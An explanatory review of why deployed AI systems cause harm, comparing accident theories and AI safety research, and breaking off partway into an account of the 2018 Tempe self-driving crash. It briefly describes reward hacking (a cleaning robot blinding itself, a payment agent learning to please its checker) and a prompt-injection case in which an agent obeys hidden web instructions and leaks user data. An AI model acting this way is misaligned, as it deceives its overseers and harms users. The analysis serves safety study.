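# Why deployed AI systems cause harm: organisational, human and assurance failures compared with technical defects

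## What it means to ask why an AI system caused harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems steer cars, flag sick patients, sort benefit claims and write software, and they sometimes harm people. When that happens, engineers, safety investigators, regulators and courts may look for the cause in the software, in the people who used or supervised it, in the organisation that built or ran it, or in the evidence that was meant to show it was safe. Much of the thinking about these causes comes from decades of research into plane crashes, reactor accidents and hospital errors. How much weight each kind of cause deserves is still in dispute.

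An invented case shows the difficulty. A hospital uses a tool that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts staff when someone is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One night the tool misses a patient. The nurse on duty takes the lack of an alert to mean that the patient is stable, and goes to another patient. By morning the patient the tool missed is in intensive care. That spring the hospital had cut the night shift from four nurses to two. The vendor had supplied a document to show that the tool was safe, but it relied on tests from other hospitals, and nobody had tried the tool on this ward.

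At least four people can give different but true answers when asked why treatment started late. An engineer can say that the model missed the signs, a ward manager that the nurse did not check, a union representative that two nurses were doing the work of four, and a safety auditor that nobody tested the tool where it was going to be used. Doctors might well have started treatment in time if any one of these things had gone differently, so the shares of causation assigned to them need not add up to 100 per cent.

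### Four places to look for a cause

The engineer is pointing to a technical defect, which is a fault in the model, data, software or hardware that makes a system behave differently from what its designers intended or its users may reasonably expect. Every detector misses some cases, so a single miss is not a defect in itself if the vendor said plainly that the tool catches eight in ten. It would be a defect if, for example, the software misread the format in which this ward's monitors send blood pressure. The remedy would then be to retrain the model, fix the data feed or correct the code.

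Some faults are hard to classify as either technical or human. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy) describes a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed the problem. The fault lay in people's choice of what the model should predict. A model can predict costs well and still fail in this way, so more cost data would not have helped.

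The ward manager's answer concerns human interaction, meaning what people do when a system produces an output or produces none. Overreliance means depending on a system for more than it can do, and it includes automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who expects it to work, as when a nurse stops looking at the bedside monitor because the tool is checking it. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or failing to act without one, despite contrary evidence, as when a nurse can see that a patient is grey and confused but still waits for an alert.

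Neither is simply a character flaw. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when operators handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Two nurses covering a ward meant for four would face those conditions, so telling them to be more careful is a weak remedy. Redesigning the interface or the task is more promising. For example, the screen could show which patients the tool cannot assess, or the ward could keep a fixed round of manual checks.

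An organisational cause is a decision, incentive, staffing choice or habit of a developer, operator or regulator that made harm more likely. The staffing cut is the obvious example here. Other examples would be a sales bonus for quick installations or a regulator's failure to ask for reports of missed alerts. Kroll and colleagues find growth targets, constant rush and hostility to bad news in the history of several disasters and in technology companies. Researchers call the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice its safety culture. Managers can address organisational causes by changing staffing and incentives, and regulators can do so by changing the rules.

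The auditor's concern is assurance, the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In many industries the central document is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts how Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that engineers should develop the argument from the start of design until the system goes out of service. A safety case done badly produces "paper safety", a bureaucratic rubber stamp. The vendor's document in the invented example is an unverified safety case, meaning that nobody has independently checked its evidence or assumptions or tested them against operation.

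England's health service has rules aimed at this gap. Under a standard called DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system must give the hospital a clinical safety case report. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, the hospital must itself assess how the system will work in its own setting and what local risks it brings, as the NHS explains in *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. Both standards are mandatory and cover clinical decision support, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A hospital that files the manufacturer's report and skips its own assessment is in roughly the same position as the invented ward. The remedy is to check the evidence, for instance by running the tool on the ward's patients for some weeks with its alerts hidden from staff, and comparing its output with what happened to the patients.

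Skipping a check is itself an organisational failing. But even a well-staffed, well-run hospital can have a safety document that is wrong for its patients, and hiring more nurses will not reveal the error.

The choice among these explanations matters because each implies that a different person should act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, which reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. Filtering the agent's inputs better or blocking it from such sites would help. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of cause overlap, and advise analysts to put each factor in the category that best helps them find a way to address it.

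A remedy applied in the wrong place can achieve little. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) traces risk in healthcare from a weakness in the data or design, through the AI's behaviour and the staff's response, to a clinical decision and then to harm. Someone may catch a model's error before it hurts anyone. Harm may also follow from correct output, for example when a clinic receives more accurate referrals than it can take. On the invented ward, a flawless model would have sounded the alarm, but a nurse would still have had to be free to answer it.

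### Trigger, condition and barrier

Causes also differ in their role in the sequence. A trigger is the event that starts the harm, here the missed alert. An underlying condition is an existing circumstance that makes the trigger more likely or its effects worse, such as the staffing cut or the ward's habit of trusting the tool. A barrier is anything that should prevent a trigger from leading to injury. The ward lacked two barriers, because the tool had never been trialled locally and a manual check had lapsed.

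These roles do not correspond one-to-one with the four places to look. A technical fault can be the trigger, but it can also be a condition that has no effect for months until an unusual patient arrives. The hospital had let the nurse's glance at the bedside monitor become the only barrier.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025), written for radiation oncology, explains the terms "active failure" and "latent condition", which come from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" theory of accidents. A flaw in a training programme is a latent condition. It may lead to different active failures, such as a member of staff mispositioning a patient one week and outlining the wrong anatomy the next. Correcting the programme therefore prevents more errors than correcting each slip.

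Safeguards are less dependable than they seem. Two physicists who check the same treatment plan in an overly busy clinic can both miss the same item. When a backup does catch a mistake, Wong and Pawlicki observe, people rarely notice that the main safeguard failed. Similarly, if a good nurse supervising an AI tool quietly catches its misses, nobody may learn how many there are.

### Explanation and blame

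Working out why an accident happened is a different job from deciding who should answer for it, and some countries give the two jobs to different bodies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, ranks its findings as probable causes or contributing factors, and recommends ways to prevent a repeat. Under the federal rule that FindLaw reproduces as *Nature of investigation*, its purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) works on the same principle in hospitals. HSSIB explains in *How we investigate* that the law protects specific evidence from disclosure and that courts cannot usually admit its reports. These protections matter because a nurse who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to say little to investigators.

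Whether someone contributed to a harm is a separate question from whether they deserve blame for it. The nurse's inaction contributed to the harm, but a fair tribunal might conclude that no reasonable nurse with that workload would have done better. If the vendor's sales staff exaggerated the tool's accuracy, they deserve blame for that, even if their claims made no difference that night because nobody on the ward had heard them.

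When a system fails, blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the responsibility when a larger system fails. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not have, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become catching such mistakes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. Similarly, Wong and Pawlicki report that it is not uncommon for hospital incident analyses to stop at human error without examining what led to it.

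Explanations that cover the whole system carry the opposite danger. If everyone contributed to a harm, people can easily conclude that no one is accountable for it, and Kroll and colleagues themselves describe how complexity lets AI developers shed responsibility. *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) suggests reconstructing how the clinicians, the tool and their surroundings performed together, and only then assigning responsibility. Working in this order may guard against both mistakes.

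### What counts as deployed, and as harm

Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" to mean the model, its data and interfaces, and the procurement, review and incentives around it. This breadth is useful because treating the model alone as the system would exclude most organisational causes of harm from the start. A deployed system, in this sense, is one in real use, together with the people and procedures it depends on.

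Some of the best evidence comes from borderline cases of that definition. Uber's self-driving test cars and Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system in cars sold to customers, were both involved in fatal crashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) argues that both were effectively in public beta-testing. AI companies also publish accounts of problems with agents that only their own staff use. Both kinds of system belong to the subject where the evidence concerns them, but their status needs to be stated each time, because a test driver or an employee of the developer is not an ordinary user.

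The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Ezell and colleagues adopt this definition, under which malfunction is only one of three routes to harm. Raji and Dobbe contrast real accidents with an older definition from AI safety research, under which an accident happens when a system produces harmful results that its designer did not expect. They think this older definition is too narrow because it focuses on the designer's intentions and neglects everyone else involved.

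### What each kind of evidence can show

No existing method detects all four kinds of cause equally well, so for each body of evidence we need to ask which causes its method can and cannot detect.

Accident theories supply concepts and hypotheses, but they cannot show how often failures occur, and an analyst's choice of theory influences which causes they find. Wong and Pawlicki warn that people who picture an accident as a chain of events tend to find causes on the front line, close to the injury, where they are most visible. Crash investigators examine a single event in the most depth. They can uncover a weak safety culture by recovering vehicle data and questioning managers, but a finding about one company is little evidence of how common the problem is.

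Experimenters can vary one thing, such as whether the machine's advice is wrong, and measure what people do. This gives strong evidence of cause and effect in human behaviour. But Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that controlled studies often use written cases or image-reading tasks, so they don't measure what happens to patients. They are also poorly suited to detecting the effects of a hospital's budget decisions.

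Field researchers study how a system is used in real work, and their conclusions about harm can change as they trace its effects further. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics in which reviewers judged a language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final documentation. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and reported no serious adverse events related to the tool. Looking only at the model's output would have given a much more alarming result. Public inquiries also examine real work, usually after the harm has occurred, and can be good at exposing what managers knew.

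Reviewers of a safety case can check whether its argument is coherent and its evidence exists, but they cannot learn from the document alone whether a gap they found ever hurt anyone. AI developers can reconstruct an event more easily because they may have the full logs, including an agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. But developers also choose what to publish, and some explanations serve their interests better than others.

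Incident databases cover many cases, but Ezell and colleagues note that they rest largely on public information and usually lack those logs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, pairs each type of harm with a primary type of failure, but presents the pairing only as a documented association, not a causal mechanism. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found that 16% of 266 reports on medical devices that use machine learning described actual harm, but such reports also do not show how many times people used the devices without trouble. Other events are never recorded. When HSSIB opened an investigation in August 2026 into tools that listen to consultations and write up the notes, it saw signs that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents were not yet mature, as HTN reported in *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in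 hospitals* (2026).

Courts and later analysts mostly examine accidents that others have already explained. A court can compel testimony, but it decides whether a particular party breached a duty, so it may overlook causes that can't be attributed to a defendant in the case. Analysts who re-examine an accident using a different theory sometimes identify a different cause. If the facts have not changed, the disagreement is about what should count as an explanation.

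## Theories of accidents and of AI failure

Investigators need some idea of how accidents happen to decide whom to interview and which records to collect. Machine-learning researchers have mostly looked for faults in how designers specify and train a system. Sociologists, psychologists and safety engineers began by studying reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and have paid more attention to how a system's parts and the people around it affect one another. Their theories differ on questions that evidence could settle, such as whether adding a safeguard always makes a system safer.

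### Faults in design and training

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest version of the technical account. It defines an accident in terms of what the designer expected, a definition Raji and Dobbe find too narrow. The paper sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or may know the right one but lack the resources to check often whether the system meets it. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns badly because its data are poor or its model is too simple.

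This gives them five problems, which they illustrate with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its objective does not mention vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.
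- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office, and its methods are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking are forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. More data will not fix them, because a system with the wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", as Amodei and colleagues put it. The American model that used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness had this kind of problem.

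The technical account is attractive partly because the same mechanism turns up in very different products, so a remedy found for one might work for others. Side effects are one example. A designer cannot list every object that a robot might break, but could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty is the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. A robot with this penalty would avoid breaking a vase, but it would also try to stop people from moving chairs, because any change to the room counts against it. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The designer must still define "nothing", because a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box can do a lot of damage.

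Amodei and colleagues also argue that as AI moves from making recommendations, which a person can check before any harm occurs, to controlling machinery directly, it can do harm that people are not always able to correct. If this argument is right, technical causes should account for a growing share of harm as people hand more work to AI agents.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) offers some support. It classifies 125 confirmed failures involving "skills", which are packages of guidance that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Faults in how the skill implemented the task caused 86 of the failures (68.8 per cent). Only two occurred because a skill's description led the agent to use it where it did not apply. However, the study looked only for causes in the skills and their technical surroundings, so it could not have found organisational causes, such as a manager skipping a review.

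### Products that do not work

Reward hacking requires a system that is good at pursuing its objective. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many deployed products are not good at this, and that people debating AI ethics and safety tend to overlook whether a product works. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology led to the reported harm.

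Some of these products are meant to do something impossible, such as infer from a person's face whether they are a criminal. Others have engineering faults. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula to limit the assistance it paid to people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical figures, and people later reported sudden, drastic cuts. Others fail when people start using them. In one year, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.

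The remaining cases involve false or misleading claims. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product at its default setting, the product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent. But its promotional material had used 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the default.

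The visa cancellations that followed a 2015 check for cheating in English exams are hard to blame on technical defects alone. A testing company used voice recognition to check exams taken in Britain, and classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas anyway. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. Whatever the true rate, the department made an organisational decision to act on evidence that nobody there could assess.

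Raji and colleagues focused on how the product itself contributed to each failure and set aside failures in its surroundings, so their 283 cases cannot show how often the product is the main problem. The sample also ends before general-purpose chatbots and agents came into wide use. Still, their account suggests that harm from products that do not work should fall as models improve and buyers test them, whereas the account of Amodei and colleagues suggests that reward hacking could become more dangerous, because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to do it harmfully.

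### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that four things went wrong together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

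Perrow thinks that two properties make such accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not anticipate. The other is tight coupling, which means, as AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* explains, that a process once started must finish within a certain time, so nobody can pause it to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when part of it fails the reason is usually clear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later small failures will combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in such systems, even though they are rare.

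Trying harder is therefore not enough. Designers would have to simplify the system or loosen the links between its parts, and society should abandon some systems if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once. Suppose a company's AI agent reads invoices, updates the stock records and pays suppliers within seconds. Holding payments overnight would loosen the links between these steps but slow the process.

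Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer accidents than readers might expect from its fame. Perrow says that the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl disaster were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He considers ordinary component failures far more common than normal accidents, and blames many of these failures on pressure to produce.

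Critics object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. If an analyst can decide after an accident that a plant was complex, no accident will count against the theory. Coupling is also hard to judge in advance. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers mishandled the date, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, although extensive repairs beforehand had also helped. In reply to the critics, he cites Wolf and Berniker, who devised measures of both properties for the petroleum industry and found support for the theory. Those measures were designed for refineries, however, and would need substantial changes before anyone could apply them to a chain of AI agents.

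### Layers of defence

In James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, safeguards are slices with holes in them. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises the idea as serious harm usually requiring failures on several levels. The active failures and latent conditions described earlier can both create holes.

Latent conditions matter because they can disable several safeguards at once. Suppose that a hospital ward has a sepsis tool and two separate manual checks, and that each misses one sick patient in ten. If the misses are independent, all three will miss the same patient only once in 1,000 cases. But if managers leave the ward short-staffed one night in five, and nobody does either manual check on those nights, the overall miss rate rises to about one in 48 (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208). The staffing decision makes missed cases about 20 times as common, even though the tool's accuracy hasn't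 changed.

In 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes how cost-cutting and political pressure had led the company to eliminate refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. No single decision made the plant unsafe, but Leveson argues that by the time of the leak almost any slight error would have set off a major accident.

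An analyst who looks back from an accident can nearly always find safeguards that failed and call them holes. Perrow illustrates how much hindsight matters with another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, which safety inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it leaked toxic gas, and the inspectors came back and found "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow also complains that when investigators find certain conditions at the site of an accident, nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

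A defender of the model can reply that people should apply it before anything goes wrong. A hospital could list its safeguards, test each one and record how often a backup catches what the main check missed. Researchers could then test the model by checking whether hospitals with more latent conditions have more accidents. Without such comparisons, the model is a useful checklist but weak evidence about what caused a particular accident.

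### How people come to accept a risk

Reason's model explains little about how a competent team can watch a weakness in its defences grow and leave it uncorrected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an answer in her study of the Challenger launch. The shuttle was lost 73 seconds after lift-off in 1986, when hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Leveson notes that data from earlier launches had shown gas getting past the rings and eroding them. Engineers had also raised concerns about how the rings would behave in cold weather.

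Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. It begins when a team notices damage that the design does not allow for. The team investigates and, when nothing terrible happens, decides that this amount of damage is acceptable. After the next flight, the team finds slightly more damage and compares it with the new limit instead of the original design. After enough safe returns, the damage looks normal to the team.

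On Vaughan's reading, people at NASA mostly followed the organisation's rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted. The more familiar story is one of reckless managers, and *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025) summarises the official inquiry as finding that NASA had ignored engineers' warnings and pressed on despite known risks. If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers would achieve little, and an audit that checks compliance with the current limits would find nothing wrong. A software team could drift in the same way with an AI coding agent. The team might hold an inquiry the first time the agent deletes the wrong file, but by the tenth time everyone would accept that this sometimes happens and keep a backup.

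### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's own theory starts from accidents that the idea of failure explains poorly. One happened at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The flow of water therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

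The computer had done what its requirements said and no component had failed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Someone needed to notice that "leave everything as it is" is a dangerous instruction in the middle of a reaction.

Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts begin with a safety constraint, a statement of what must never happen. They then identify the controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, and the actions it can take. The controller relies on a process model, its picture of the system's current state, which feedback keeps up to date. Accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce the constraint, often because the controller's picture no longer matches reality.

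As an example, suppose this time that the sepsis tool works exactly as specified. It scores a patient only if it has a blood pressure reading from the past four hours, and otherwise displays nothing. The constraint is that no patient with signs of sepsis should wait more than an hour for a doctor. The nurse is the controller, who can examine patients and call the doctor, and gets feedback from the tool and the bedside monitor.

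One night a patient takes off the blood pressure cuff to sleep. The readings stop, and after four hours the tool displays nothing. The nurse has come to believe that a blank screen means a stable patient, so does not call the doctor. The tool meets its specification and the nurse acts sensibly on a false belief, but the patient goes untreated. The flaw is in the feedback, because the screen looks the same for a stable patient as for one the tool cannot assess.

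In a second loop above this one, the ward manager controls staffing and learns about the tool from a monthly count of its alerts. The count leaves out patients the tool never scored, so the manager believes the tool is covering the night shift and cuts the number of nurses. The vendor, above the manager, never hears about the blank screens and so has no reason to change them. Three repairs follow from the analysis: displaying "no data" on the screen, reporting unscored patients to the manager, and requiring the hospital to tell the vendor about them.

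Real accidents involve the same layered control loops. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) re-examines the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. An automatic device closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas building up in the reactor. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with the chemical used to warm it. Tests had once correctly shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Regulators mostly checked that the company had the right documents. Old tests of an AI product may likewise no longer hold if its model or users have changed.

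Leveson also argues that choosing a root cause is partly arbitrary. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO" and the plane turned towards the mountains. An analyst could blame the pilot for not checking, the airline for poor training, or the chart maker and the database supplier for using different codes for the same beacon. Each explanation fits the facts, so the choice may depend more on the analyst than on the accident.

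Some evidence suggests that looking for control problems finds more of them. The best comparison Leveson cites took place at a fertiliser plant. One expert team used HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from intended operation, and recommended 436 actions before the plant opened, but it missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team, which didn't know about the fire, then applied STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. It found the flaw with less than half the people and time. This answers the criticism that the method finds flaws only in hindsight better than re-analysing an old accident could. But the comparison covered only one plant, and Leveson, who devised STAMP, acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons and that most have weaknesses.

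### Bringing system safety to AI

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. For example, developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs look fair. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests can become training data for the next model. Dobbe therefore wants designers to include the patrols and the source of the data in the system they analyse.

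Training makes bad outputs less likely but cannot guarantee that none will occur, so Dobbe recommends safeguards outside the model that work even when the model is wrong. Operators' mistakes are a product of their surroundings. Designers and operators also come to understand the same system differently, so someone has to compare their views of it regularly. Dobbe also expects systems to drift towards higher risk under pressure to cut costs. Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems can detect the drift, provided staff do not expect punishment for speaking up.

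Dobbe sets out four conditions for adequate control. A controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the ability to act, a way to observe the system's state, and a model of how the system behaves. Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The risk-scoring system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, did not model how an accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguards. The diagnosis is persuasive, but it is retrospective, so it does not show that an analyst would have spotted the gaps in time.

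Kroll and colleagues draw on some of the same disasters, but put more weight on what people knew beforehand. They argue that the hazards behind Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger were well known, and that social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on them. They reject the idea that these were freak accidents arising from unforeseeable interactions. They think computing has failed to learn three lessons from this history. Organisations need better ways to perceive, discuss and analyse risk. Organisations also need to be able to trace each requirement to its origin and each responsibility to a person. Engineers should treat social and organisational dynamics as a central part of their job.

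Perrow would accept much of this for Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger. His main disagreement with Kroll and colleagues is about Three Mile Island. Three of the four failures there had happened before, which supports their view. But the designers had not foreseen how steam could mislead the operators, which supports Perrow. People can know about every part of a hazard without anyone imagining how the parts could combine. Hindsight is also a problem, because warnings are much easier to find once everyone knows which ones mattered.

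A more specific objection to using control analysis on AI is that neural networks learn their behaviour from examples rather than from written instructions. Leveson writes that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, when that intention was unsafe. This describes the chemical reactor well, because somebody had written down the instruction to freeze the controls, but no developer intends a neural network to classify a particular sick patient as healthy. Dobbe concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to formulate good process models for them. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) add that people often disagree about what "safe" means in a given setting, and that mathematics alone cannot settle the disagreement.

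One reply is that analysts can constrain the system without predicting what the model will do. A bank can require a human signature on large payments without knowing why an agent might make a bad one. Developers can also limit where a product operates. The security firm Trail of Bits recommends stating an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which an AI system is designed to behave properly. Dobbe goes further and suggests that trying to formulate constraints can help people see when they should not use AI at all.

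These replies work well for a sepsis tool, which does one job in one kind of setting. They are less convincing for a general-purpose agent that can send emails, write code and spend money, because the list of things it must never do has no obvious end. Amodei and colleagues described the same difficulty in their vase example.

### Where the predictions differ

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices, then adds a second AI model to check each payment before the money leaves. The theories predict different results.

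Reason's model implies that fewer bad payments should get through, as long as the two AI models make different mistakes. If both learned from similar data, their weaknesses, which Reason calls holes, may line up. The company can test this by checking whether the AI models miss the same invoices more often than expected by chance.

Perrow's theory implies that the checker may itself cause accidents through an unforeseen interaction with the agent, especially if payments go out instantly. Something similar happened with a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control software to protect against errors. Leveson reports that all the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

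In Vaughan's theory, the problem develops over months as staff override a warning, see no harm and override the next one a little sooner. The sign of this is a rising number of overrides before the accident, while everyone is still following the rules.

On Leveson's theory, the company could lose money even if both models meet their specifications. The checker might be given the amount of each payment but not whether the supplier's bank details had changed the day before. In that case, giving the checker the missing information would help, while making either model more accurate would not.

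Amodei and colleagues would worry about how the company trains the agent. If the agent earns its reward whenever the checker approves a payment, it may learn to satisfy the checker instead of paying the right bills. No other theory here predicts that harm could increase because the agent's measured performance has improved. Raji and colleagues would first ask whether the checker can detect a false invoice at all. The company could find out by testing the checker on real invoices before buying it.

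After a loss, the company's emails would help show which theory explains it. Kroll and colleagues would expect them to contain a warning that nobody had acted on. If the loss was one of Perrow's normal accidents, there would be no such warning, because nobody had thought of that combination of events.

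## Investigations of crashes involving automated vehicles

When an automated car kills someone, its records often show, to within a fraction of a second, what the software detected and where the person behind the wheel was looking. Investigators can test rival explanations against this timeline. The best-documented cases include an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a driverless Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and two Fords that hit stationary cars in Texas and Pennsylvania in 2024. The NTSB investigated the Uber and Ford crashes. The Cruise case is best known through the work of outside firms the company hired.

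### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that cannot fine a company, recall a car or decide who is liable. Federal law also bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages, according to its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Under its party system, the agency invites organisations with relevant knowledge to help gather the facts, while its own staff write the analysis. In Tempe the parties were Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. This gives investigators access to engineers who understand the system, but a company whose conduct is in question also supplies much of the evidence. Investigators therefore look for independent records to compare it with. In Tempe they had the car's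 sensor data, video from inside the car, the log of a tablet on the dashboard and the operator's phone records.

Investigators cannot use some crash data without the manufacturer's help. After the 2024 crashes, Ford had to decrypt the recordings from the driver-facing camera system with a special tool from the supplier. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that without Ford's help, neither the agency nor the police could have established whether the automation was on.

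An NTSB report sets out the facts, analyses them and lists findings, including causes the investigators ruled out. The board then states the probable cause and any contributing factors, and makes recommendations. The probable cause is only a sentence or two long, so anyone who reads only that will miss most of what the investigators found.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, it asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data that automated vehicles should record. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, to apply that definition to new vehicles. In 2020 the board classed both agencies' responses as unacceptable. The United States still had no such requirement when the Ford crashes happened, and one of the cars failed to save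 some of the most important data.

### Tempe: what the software did

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber had fitted it with an experimental system that did all the driving on pre-mapped routes. A 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

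The car recorded this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Found no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Predicted that it would stay still or drive along the next lane |
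| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still, then that it would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She died at the scene.

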